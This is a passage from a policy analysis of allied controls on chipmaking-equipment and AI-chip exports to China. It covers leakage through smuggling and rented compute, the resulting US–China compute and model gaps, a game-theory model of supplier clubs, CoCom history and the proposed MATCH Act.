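| Destinations | China | All, with a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions | All outside the EU |
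| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories | Individual review for risk of military use | Review of the end user and end use, with no published presumption |
| China named | Yes | No | No |

Neither ally named China. According to METI's transcript, Nishimura said in April that Japan had no particular country in mind, was not following the United States and was not imposing a ban. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, cited national security in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). In March she mentioned the "geopolitical context" without naming China or ASML, according to the BBC's *US-China chip war*.

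These statements describe the wording of the rules accurately but reveal little about their purpose. Japan lets exporters use a general licence, which covers many shipments at once, for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Exports to about 160 others, including China, need individual approval. Of those, China was by far the largest market for the machines. The Japanese news agency Jiji Press named China as the target in its headline, *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (Jiji Press, 2023) ("Semiconductor controls take effect on 23 July, with exports to China in mind"). METI wrote that it had considered recent changes to the export controls of "relevant countries".

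The neutral wording also had a legal use. The Dutch relied on Article 9 of the EU regulation on dual-use goods, which lets a member state control additional goods for reasons of public security. The minister could therefore act by ministerial order, without a vote in parliament or agreement from other EU countries. CSIS had expected the Dutch to rely on a part of EU law about weapons of mass destruction, and thought this explained why the American rules emphasized nuclear weapons.

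An ally's published control list shows only part of what it has agreed to. The Dutch government expected 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year afterwards, but the Dutch text gives no estimate of how many it would refuse. CSIS had warned that a change from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial might never become public. Two members of a supplier club could have identical lists but allow very different sales. To trust each other, they would need to share their licensing decisions as well as their rules.

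### Closing the gaps between the lists

The three countries' controls still differed at the end of summer 2023. The United States had not listed most of Japan's additional deposition tools, and none of the three countries had restricted the older immersion machines. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) explains that the United States revised its rules in October in two documents, one on chips and one on equipment, which took effect on 17 November. The equipment rule brought the American list closer to the Japanese and Dutch lists, and went further than the Dutch controls in one respect.

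American export controls normally don't apply to a foreign machine if American parts make up only a small share of its value. The Bureau of Industry and Security reduced the permitted share to zero for immersion lithography machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm that were going to advanced Chinese factories, so any American part would bring a Dutch machine under American control. But it exempted machines from countries that had their own controls on them. The Dutch government could therefore regain the right to decide on ASML's exports of these machines by adopting the restriction itself.

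In September 2024, the Netherlands extended its controls to immersion machines with exactly that range of overlay through an amending order, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2024), which took effect the day after publication. The explanatory note justifies the change by the machines' possible military uses and does not mention the American rule. The government expected only nine applications at first and five a year after that.

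The next Dutch extension, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2025), took effect on 1 April 2025. It added more deposition tools, cleaning equipment, and instruments that look for defects or measure overlay. It also closed off some ways of getting more out of a factory's existing machines by requiring exporters to have a licence for equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion scanner by as little as 1%, and for software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks. Japan widened its own controls on important and emerging technologies in May 2025, according to a METI briefing.

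In November 2025 part of the Dutch list became European law. The European Commission had added the more accurate immersion machines and several other items to the EU's common control list, so the Netherlands removed them from its national list, according to *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Staatscourant, 2025). All 27 EU countries now require a licence to export these items. The older immersion machines stayed only on the Dutch list. The EU change came almost three years after the talks in Washington and covered only the less contentious part of what the three countries had agreed.

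### Exemptions as a reward

In December 2024 the United States extended its control over foreign-made goods to the chipmaking machines it had left out in 2022. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) describes two new foreign direct product rules in that month's package, one for chipmaking equipment going to China and certain other destinations, and one for goods going to particular companies on an American blacklist. The package also introduced the restrictions on high-bandwidth memory. It added eight entries to the American control list and revised eight more, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

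The equipment rule exempts exports from 33 countries, which the bureau lists in *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (Bureau of Industry and Security). They include Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom and most of the EU. Toolmakers exporting from these countries need only the licences that their own governments require. Without the exemption, ASML and Tokyo Electron would have needed US licences as well.

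The exemption lets an ally's companies deal with one licensing office, which they know and can lobby. It also leaves the ally's government with the final say over its own exports, which matters a good deal to politicians who have to deny following American orders. A government that refused to align would lose both benefits, so the exemption gives it a reason to restrict sales it might otherwise have allowed. The United States gains too, because the Dutch and Japanese authorities do the enforcement.

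South Korea and Taiwan are not on the list, although a group of countries that wanted to withhold finished AI chips would need both. South Korea has a small but sophisticated equipment industry, and CSIS argued in 2023 that the arrangement should expand to include South Korea. Under the December rule, a Korean company that builds its machines with American technology may need an American licence for a sale that a Japanese competitor can make without one. The list had not changed by December 2025, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*.

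The 33 exempt countries include Iceland and Luxembourg, which are not important suppliers of chipmaking machines, so exemption was an imprecise measure of alignment. The bureau had already tried a more exact method. Its licence exception Implemented Export Controls covers selected advanced technologies and waives the American licence item by item for countries that have adopted equivalent controls. Japan, Denmark and Finland joined the table of eligible countries in September 2024 (*Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations*, Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

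Exempting a whole country also leaves a gap whenever its controls lag behind American ones. The first additions to Dutch controls after the American package of December 2024 took effect four months later, and Chinese buyers had used similar delays in the past to stockpile. Some members of Congress have since lost patience with this approach and proposed the MATCH Act, which would put more pressure on allies to keep up.

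### What the three countries were trying to do

All three governments justified their rules by citing the danger of military use. The US Bureau of Industry and Security cited nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It described AI as one of the technologies that make China's armed forces and police more capable, and noted China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. The Dutch explanatory note and the Japanese summary do not discuss AI. The Dutch note refers to advanced weapons and the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies, and the Japanese summary refers to diversion to military use.

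The understanding therefore denied China access, which it could not have regained by testing its models or limiting its training runs. The three countries' regulations did not restrict AI development at home either, and each restriction on China made American companies' lead slightly more secure.

Some of the legal tools could still be used to enforce AI safety rules. The Dutch regulation allows the minister to attach conditions to a licence and to withdraw it if the buyer breaks them. A supplier club could use a similar power to supply machines only to buyers that follow those rules. The Dutch government, however, expected to use its power mainly to make sure that a machine reached the right factory and was used only as approved. It has not tested whether a limit on AI training would count as a matter of public security under EU law.

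## How much did the controls leak, and what did they do to China's AI capacity?

Chinese factories bought far more foreign chipmaking equipment after the controls began than before, but they could no longer get the best lithography machines. They still make only a small share of the world's AI chips. Chinese developers made up part of the shortfall with smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. By late 2026 China had roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet its best models trailed American ones by only about six to nine months.

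### Equipment sales after 2022

For its October 2025 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales figures from the five largest toolmakers. Their combined revenue from China reached $38 billion in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of their worldwide revenue rose from about 25% to 39%.

These totals overstate the leak. They count sales to any chip factory in China, which would include those owned by Korean and Taiwanese companies. Most of the sales were also legal, because the three governments had left equipment for older chips largely unrestricted, and buying a machine to make car chips doesn't evade a rule about AI. The committee was arguing for tighter controls, but its figures come from the toolmakers. The figures show that China's spending didn't fall under the controls, though the controls changed what it bought.

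China took 26% of the immersion machines that ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Its share of ASML's revenue was smaller, because EUV machines cost much more and go only to other countries. After the Dutch restricted the newest immersion models in late 2023, Chinese orders for them fell to zero in 2024. According to the committee, orders nearly tripled for the NXT:1980i, an older model that the first Dutch rule did not cover but that can also make 7 nm chips.

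Chinese companies spent about $13 billion on DUV scanners in 2024 and 2025 and built up an estimated stock of more than 300, according to *ASML* (2026), published by the Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu. The site puts China's share of ASML's machine revenue at 49% in the first half of 2024, 41% for the full year and 33% in 2025.

The share then fell further, to 14% in the second quarter of 2026, and partly recovered to 23% in the third, according to the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *ASML對陸設備銷售暴增109％ 美國加碼出口管制難阻中國半導體擴產* (2026) ("ASML's equipment sales to China jump 109%; tighter US export controls struggle to stop China's chip expansion"). ASML expects about 20% for the year. Customers may have been buying ahead of the proposed MATCH Act, but ASML attributes the demand to the new factories China is building.

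China's falling share of ASML's sales is weak evidence that the controls were restricting its purchases. ASML's sales of EUV machines to other countries grew quickly over the same period, which lowers China's share even if its own purchases hold steady. A factory that stocked up in 2024 also has less to buy in 2026.

### Gaps between the three countries' rules

By the end of 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restricted mostly the same advanced machines, but their rules on selling to individual Chinese companies differed. An American toolmaker usually needs a licence to sell anything to a company on the Entity List, the main American export blacklist. ASML and Tokyo Electron usually don't, because the Dutch and Japanese rules mostly restrict types of machine and place only some limits on particular buyers. Many etching and deposition machines can make both ordinary and advanced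 chips, so blacklisted factories could keep buying them from allied suppliers.

The House Select Committee found that the three American toolmakers' annual sales to Chinese companies on an American government blacklist at the time of the sale fell by about $1 billion between 2022 and 2024, or 56%, to $786 million. Over the same period, ASML and Tokyo Electron's combined annual sales to such companies more than tripled, rising by at least $2.8 billion to $4.2 billion.

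Only part of that gain was backfilling. ASML has no American rival in lithography, so most of its $2.98 billion did not replace American sales. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is a better guide to backfilling because the company competes with American toolmakers. Washington also blacklisted some existing customers during these years. In early 2025, the two companies' sales to blacklisted buyers were running below the 2024 level but above the 2022 level.

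Purchases also moved from one Chinese company to another. Lam's sales to companies already on the lists fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to all the companies the US had listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee infers that newer factories took over the buying before the US government noticed them. It adds that Chinese firms can cooperate without owning each other, so a rule covering every subsidiary of a listed company would still miss some of this trade.

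The United States itself allowed some equipment sales to China. From January 2021 to late 2024, two toolmakers applied for 262 licences to supply SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, or its affiliates. The Commerce Department approved 149, refused 27, and either left the rest pending or returned them without a decision. The approved equipment was probably for making older chips, but Washington was approving these sales while asking its allies to restrict their own.

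ASML also kept servicing machines in China. Its 2024 annual report mentions seven repair centres, one of them in China. ASML asked Washington for licences to send items to its Chinese repair businesses and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei. Washington had approved none of the applications that the committee saw, but most of ASML's exports leave from the Netherlands and don't need American approval. The allies had therefore made little use of their option to withdraw service.

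EUV lithography is the only part of the equipment controls with no visible leak. The Netherlands has kept the machines out of China, and because its rule covers all of China, a buyer can't get around it by setting up a new company.

### Smuggled processors

Finished processors have proved much easier to smuggle. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, about a third of the AI compute in the country. The group is 90% confident that the number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

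Epoch AI reached this estimate by blending the results of two methods, with more weight on the first. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and scaled it up on the assumption that investigators find about a quarter of smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each sells, which gave about 700,000.

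Two cases account for more than four-fifths of the alleged chips. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth arrived. In the other, Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and couldn't find about 50,000 of the chips Megaspeed had bought. Megaspeed denies smuggling. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the missing chips. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total falls by more than a third.

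Trade records offer a way to check for smuggling without relying on accusations. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is consistent with unreported trade through Malaysia.

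In December 2026, the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. At about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, that is enough power for 1.2 million H100s. The estimate is hard to compare directly with Epoch AI's because it extends almost a year beyond it and newer chips do more work per watt. Both estimates imply that at least hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled.

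By Epoch AI's figures, smuggling roughly tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Smugglers had begun moving Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell chips. The US government also stopped sales of a legal alternative for part of 2025, which gave buyers another reason to turn to the grey market.

### Rented processors

In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies could use, in China or abroad.

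| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The largest item is also the least certain. ChinaTalk estimated it by adding up known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and applying a multiplier to account for unreported ones. A single cluster in Johor, Malaysia, linked to ByteDance and Oracle, accounts for much of the uncertainty. A colleague separately estimated the total from the computing needs of Chinese models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. This agreement supports the total but not its division among the four sources.

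People in the data-centre trade told Caijing that many Chinese firms train abroad. ChinaTalk later doubted that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because signals take time to travel between China and the data centre. This objection seems weak, because during training the processors exchange data mainly with each other, inside one building or campus, and the developer only has to send instructions and collect results. Chinese limits on sending data out of the country are a more plausible obstacle.

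Smuggled and rented chips together come to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or just over half of the compute China has. In November Grunewald put their share at almost half. The leakage rate depends instead on how many restricted chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. It would be about half if they would have bought 3 million H100-equivalents, and about a quarter if they would have bought 6 million. The true rate would be lower, because some Chinese companies would have rented capacity abroad anyway to serve foreign customers.

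Even the lower rate would matter for a limit on frontier training. The smuggled chips alone could supply several runs of the size Barnett describes if one owner gathered them in one place. Smugglers mostly deliver them in smaller lots to many buyers, but the rented clusters are already concentrated.

### Sales that Washington allowed

The first American chip rule, issued in October 2022, restricted chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but roughly the same arithmetic speed as its restricted chips. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the United States restricted those too a year later, according to ChinaTalk.

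Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200. China bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, worth almost $18 billion, with the combined arithmetic power of about 224,000 H100s. That comparison understates their usefulness, because the H20 moves data in and out of memory very quickly, which matters most when a company runs a finished model for its users. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for that work. Because the rule was based on arithmetic speed, it limited training more than the use of finished models.

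In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, which halted sales. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips reached China illegally over the next three months. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then imposed its own restrictions on H20 imports, as Epoch AI notes.

In December 2025 Washington went further and allowed sales of the H200, a processor suited to training frontier models, but few have arrived. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026, fewer than the number Nvidia's auditors at first couldn't find at Megaspeed. They would add only about 1.4% to ChinaTalk's total. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia left Chinese sales of data-centre processors out of its revenue forecast for the first quarter of fiscal 2027.

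Mills also reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund. If that is accurate, the department had not checked who the buyer was. A supplier club that offered chips on condition of good behaviour would need to vet its buyers much more carefully.

### What Chinese factories produce

Chinese companies hold a low single-digit percentage of the world market for advanced logic chips, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. SMIC makes most of China's advanced logic chips, and its advanced capacity has grown only a little since the United States blacklisted it in 2020. SMIC doesn't publish the share of its advanced chips that work, so outsiders can't calculate its output from the number of machines it owns.

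This partly explains why estimates of Huawei's 2025 production range from 200,000 to 800,000 AI processors. Press reports put the output of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, at 250,000. ChinaTalk counts about 650,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 of the older 910Bs since the start of 2024. Together, these two chips make up more than three-quarters of the compute that ChinaTalk lists as "made by Chinese companies".

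The highest figure depends on Huawei's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory, without which its output would fall by more than half. That stockpile may have come from a foundry's breach of export controls. Chips labelled as Chinese can therefore depend partly on leakage, and Huawei's 2025 totals are a poor guide to what China could make if every foreign source were cut off.

American companies were due to install more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. Even the highest estimate for Huawei is under 6% of that number. Many of the American chips were also Blackwells, which have two to four times the performance of an Ascend 910C.

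Satellite images show the same difference in a single data centre. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. They estimate that the campus has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computers but only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They expect the campus to remain far behind until at least 2028.

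### The gap in compute and the gap in models

The United States acquired 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and 78% of that added in the first half of 2026. China had about 10%. These figures come from an October 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, summarised in 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("US holds over 70% of global AI compute, widening its gap with China"). China had 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip had about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

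Other estimates are similar. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and Dan Wang puts it at seven times as much in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. ChinaTalk's total for China is about 14% of the world's AI compute, partly because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave a very different estimate, putting China at 21% of the world's computing capacity and the United States at 46%, according to Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. His estimate covers all computing, much of which has nothing to do with AI, so it doesn't contradict the others.

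The gap between the best models is harder to measure, but most recent estimates put it at under a year. A witness at a congressional hearing in April 2026 described China as about seven months behind, according to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*. In November Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. But Stanford's AI Index found that the top American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to MeriTalk.

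A percentage lead on a test can give quite a different impression from a lead in months. Many tests have a maximum score, and strong models' scores bunch together near it, so a small difference in score may hide a large difference on long or unfamiliar tasks.

The gap in compute can also be expressed as time. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If American capacity has grown at that rate, China's lag in years is:

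ln(ratio of American to Chinese compute) ÷ ln(3.3)

A ratio of seven gives a lag of about 20 months, and a ratio of nine gives about 22 months. In late 2026, China therefore had about as much AI compute as the United States had in early 2025, but its best models were about as good as American models from early or mid 2026.

### Why a large compute gap can go with a small model gap

A country has much more compute than any one training run uses. Companies use most of it to serve users, run experiments and train models that never lead the field. China's stock of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is many times what Barnett thinks a run requires. A Chinese company with good access to chips can therefore train a model close to the frontier even though China has far fewer chips overall. The shortage does more to limit how many ideas the company can try before the run and how many customers it can serve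 afterwards.

Extra compute also brings diminishing returns. Scaling laws are usually power laws, in which a model's prediction error falls by a fixed percentage each time compute is multiplied by a fixed amount. If the error were proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, a developer with a ninth of the compute would have an error only about 12% higher, though that difference can still matter a great deal on hard tasks.

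Followers need less compute because leaders have already found out what works. Researchers publish some of their methods, and competitors can also use distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists distillation of American models, smuggled chips and rented chips as the three sources that kept Chinese companies close behind. Distillation doesn't require breaking the chip controls, but it works only while there is a better model to copy, so it may help a developer stay near the front without helping it take the lead.

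Chinese developers have also adapted to scarcity. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them as pushed by limited resources and government policy to pursue other kinds of progress. But once a Chinese company publishes a more efficient method, it loses that advantage, because an American company can use the same method on many more chips.

Compute may become more important if AI systems do more of the research themselves. Parrack argues that a country with nine times the compute can run far more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, and can put more AI workers into its economy and armed forces. On this view, a small gap between American and Chinese models is a poor guide to the future. Parrack also considers the objection that China's low national total would matter less if China pooled its compute in one project and the United States couldn't.

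### Did the controls cause the gap?

People who credit the controls with slowing China mostly point to hardware. Cottier and Bye blame the controls for Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency. The controls would also explain why SMIC expanded slowly in advanced chips while Chinese factories expanded quickly in older ones, which the rules didn't restrict. Industry-wide problems, such as a lack of skilled engineers, would probably have slowed both.

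Chinese AI companies may also have less compute than American ones because they have less money. Chan told the House Select Committee in April 2026 that Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, were short of compute because of both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones even under free trade, in which case the controls account for only part of the difference.

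The grey market helps distinguish between the two explanations. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Buyers would not pay that premium if they could get the same machines legally. The premium, and the large clusters that Chinese companies rent abroad, show that these companies had money for more chips than the rules let them buy, but not how many more.

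Critics reply that the controls handed the market to Chinese suppliers. Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese chipmakers reached 41%, according to Mills. Brookings' *Ball game's over* presents the United States as already out of China's AI chip market. ASML makes a similar argument about equipment. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese customers have no strong motive to develop replacements while they can still buy from ASML.

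ASML has an interest in this conclusion because it earns about a fifth of its revenue in China. Anthropic has an interest on the other side because it competes with Chinese developers, and in its paper on AI leadership in 2028 it urges the United States not to squander its advantage. These interests don't prove that either company is wrong.

The market shares are evidence that Chinese chipmakers gained customers, but they don't prove that these firms made more chips than they would have otherwise. Their share would rise even if their output stayed the same, because Nvidia could sell less. Beijing's own limits on the H20 also pushed buyers towards domestic chips.

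China was already trying to replace foreign equipment before the broad controls. The House Select Committee cites a 2015 Chinese roadmap that called for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030, and $52 billion from state investment funds in 2014 and 2019. The controls may still have helped this effort by giving private chipmakers, who had preferred proven foreign machines, a reason to try Chinese ones.

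If a shortage of American chips was driving China's search for substitutes, the decision to allow H200 sales should have weakened it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the offer did not appear to change China's push for its own AI hardware, though it would help Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term. The evidence is weak because so few H200s arrived, but it suggests that a government can't easily restore a rival's dependence by offering to sell again after several years of restrictions.

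November 2026 may provide better evidence. Washington and American AI companies moved within a few weeks against smuggling, remote access and distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as a result. If the gap widens, it will be hard to tell how much is due to chips and how much to the loss of American models to copy. Enforcement may also soften. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says a middle course between firm enforcement and a bargain with Beijing is more likely than either.

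The two sides are partly arguing about different periods. Controls can reduce China's compute in 2026 and increase its domestic chip production in 2030. The evidence so far is stronger for the first effect, because analysts can count today's chips, while new Chinese suppliers are still years from full output.

The 2023 understanding contributed little to the compute gap of 2026. The Dutch had already blocked EUV machines, and the restrictions on finished processors were American. Chinese factories had also bought large numbers of immersion machines before the new rules took effect, and they kept buying older ones afterwards. The understanding would mainly affect factories that China is building or planning now, whose chips would reach data centres in the late 2020s.

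## Why would allies keep restricting sales, and can Washington compel them?

The 2023 restrictions will achieve little unless the Netherlands and Japan keep them in place for years. So far both have. The Dutch controls have outlasted two prime ministers, and Rutte's successor extended them twice. But both countries have companies that would earn more by selling freely, and in late 2026 the US Congress was preparing to force both governments to restrict more sales than they had agreed to.

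### A game with two suppliers

The following game is an illustration with invented numbers. Two allied countries each have a company that makes the same kind of chipmaking machine, and each government decides whether to let its company sell to a rival country. If both sell, each scores 0. If both restrict, each loses 5 in sales and gains 7 in security, for a score of 2. If only one restricts, the rival buys everything from the other ally. The country that restricts loses 5 in sales and gains no security, while the seller gains those sales and scores 5.

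| One government's choice | Score if the other sells | Score if the other restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 0 | 5 |
| Restrict | −5 | 2 |
| Sell and pay a penalty of 6 | −6 | −1 |

Without a penalty, each government does better by selling, whatever the other does. If the other sells, selling scores 0 and restricting scores −5. If the other restricts, selling scores 5 and restricting scores 2. So both sell and score 0, although each would score 2 if both restricted.

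Any penalty above 5 makes restricting the better choice whatever the other government does, so members don't need to trust each other, and if the threat works the penalty is never imposed. With a penalty between 3 and 5, a government will restrict if it trusts the other to do so, but if it expects the other to sell, it will sell too and accept the penalty. A club with weak penalties therefore depends on its members' confidence in each other, and a rumour of secret sales could break it up.

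Real governments face the same choice every year, which makes the agreement easier to sustain. A government that breaks it gains 5 once, but if the other government then starts selling too, both score 0 from then on. Keeping the agreement would have earned it 2 a year, or 6 by the third year. This deters a government only if it plans that far ahead and expects the other to notice its sales, which is less certain when both keep their licensing decisions secret.

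The problem is weaker when one country alone holds an essential input. No other country can take over its sales, so if it restricts them, it loses 5 and gains the full 7 without anyone else's help. The Netherlands is roughly in this position with EUV lithography, the one part of the equipment controls with no visible leak. Even a sole supplier will prefer to sell if it values the added security at less than 5. It also bears the whole loss from a restriction that protects all its allies, so it can reasonably ask them for something in return.

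The market for etching and deposition tools is closer to the game in the table, because American and Japanese companies compete for the same orders. After the American restrictions, competitors made some of the sales that American companies had to give up.

### Penalties that hold a club together

The economist William Nordhaus applied similar reasoning to climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Every country benefits when others cut their emissions, whether or not it cuts its own, so voluntary agreements tend to achieve little. Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. In his economic model of 15 regions, no coalition that made deep cuts was stable without the tariff. With a small tariff, a large coalition held together at moderate carbon prices, but it became harder to sustain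 as the carbon price rose because membership cost more.

A supplier club has a harder task than a climate club because it has to discipline suppliers as well as buyers. Refusing to sell chips to a buyer that ignores the rules punishes the buyer but not a supplier that keeps selling to it, and may even bring that supplier more customers.

Nordhaus's tariff would also do little harm to the country imposing it. A small tariff can even benefit that country, and he wanted trade law changed so that outsiders could not lawfully retaliate. Punishing a chip supplier, by contrast, can badly hurt the United States. If Washington cut ASML off from American parts, Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona factory would soon be short of lithography machines, so allies may well doubt that it would carry out such a threat.

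### What CoCom and Wassenaar showed

In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc. It had no treaty, and its delegates met privately in Paris. By the end of the Cold War it had 17 members, including Japan. The members decided unanimously which military, nuclear and industrial goods to list. A government that wanted to export a listed item had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could veto it.

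Each member could thus veto its competitors' sales, which eased the fear of losing business to an ally. Washington could also penalize allies by withholding aid. The Battle Act of 1951 required it to stop aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but allowed the president to make exceptions, and presidents preferred making exceptions to cutting off an ally.

This pressure failed over China, which CoCom restricted more tightly than the Soviet Union. In 1957 Britain, which wanted the trade, dropped the extra restrictions on its own. Other members followed, leaving the United States to maintain its embargo alone.

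CoCom also had trouble with companies that lied. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Norway's state-owned Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk supplied the controllers. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, so the exporters described the machines as simpler models. An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the deal to CoCom in 1985. Japan's trade ministry at first found nothing wrong, and the affair became public only in 1987.

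The following year Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and barred Toshiba itself from most US government contracts, both for three years. Harsher proposals failed after American companies that relied on Toshiba's products lobbied against them. In response to the punishment, Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports and hired more staff to check exports, but by then the machines were in a Leningrad shipyard. Lithography machines would be easier to deal with after an illegal sale, because they need parts and servicing for years.

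CoCom closed in 1994, and two years later its members joined Russia and others in the much looser Wassenaar Arrangement. Any CoCom member could block a sale. Wassenaar members cannot block each other's sales, but any of them can block a new restriction because the group adds items to its list by consensus. If one member refuses a sale and another approves essentially the same one, the second only has to notify the rest.

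The 2023 understanding has even fewer members than CoCom had, and each government still decides on its own licences, as under Wassenaar. In 2026 members of Congress proposed a bill that would take away some of that discretion. It would give Washington a veto over Dutch and Japanese sales, similar to the one CoCom members had over each other's, without giving the Dutch and Japanese a veto over American sales.

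### What the MATCH Act would require

American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may. The sponsors of the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act object to this difference. Senator Pete Ricketts said in the press release *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* that the difference "puts American companies last", and he called the existing controls a patchwork that Beijing evades through front companies.

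The bill has support from both parties. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, backs the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's page on the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), which lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors.

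The original House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), gives the Commerce and State Departments a series of deadlines, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

- Within 60 days, they list the equipment and the Chinese factories that the controls must cover.
- Within 90 days, they brief Congress on their talks with allies, including any incentives for allies to cooperate.
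- Within 150 days, they either certify that every allied supplier country has adopted matching controls or name the countries that have not.
- If they cannot certify every ally, they apply American controls directly to equipment from the countries they have named.

They can extend the 150 days once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps to comply. If President Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or in late August with the extension.

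In 2023, Japan took 177 days from the end of the January talks to put its rules into force, and the Netherlands took 217, although both had already agreed in principle. Both countries would have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one.

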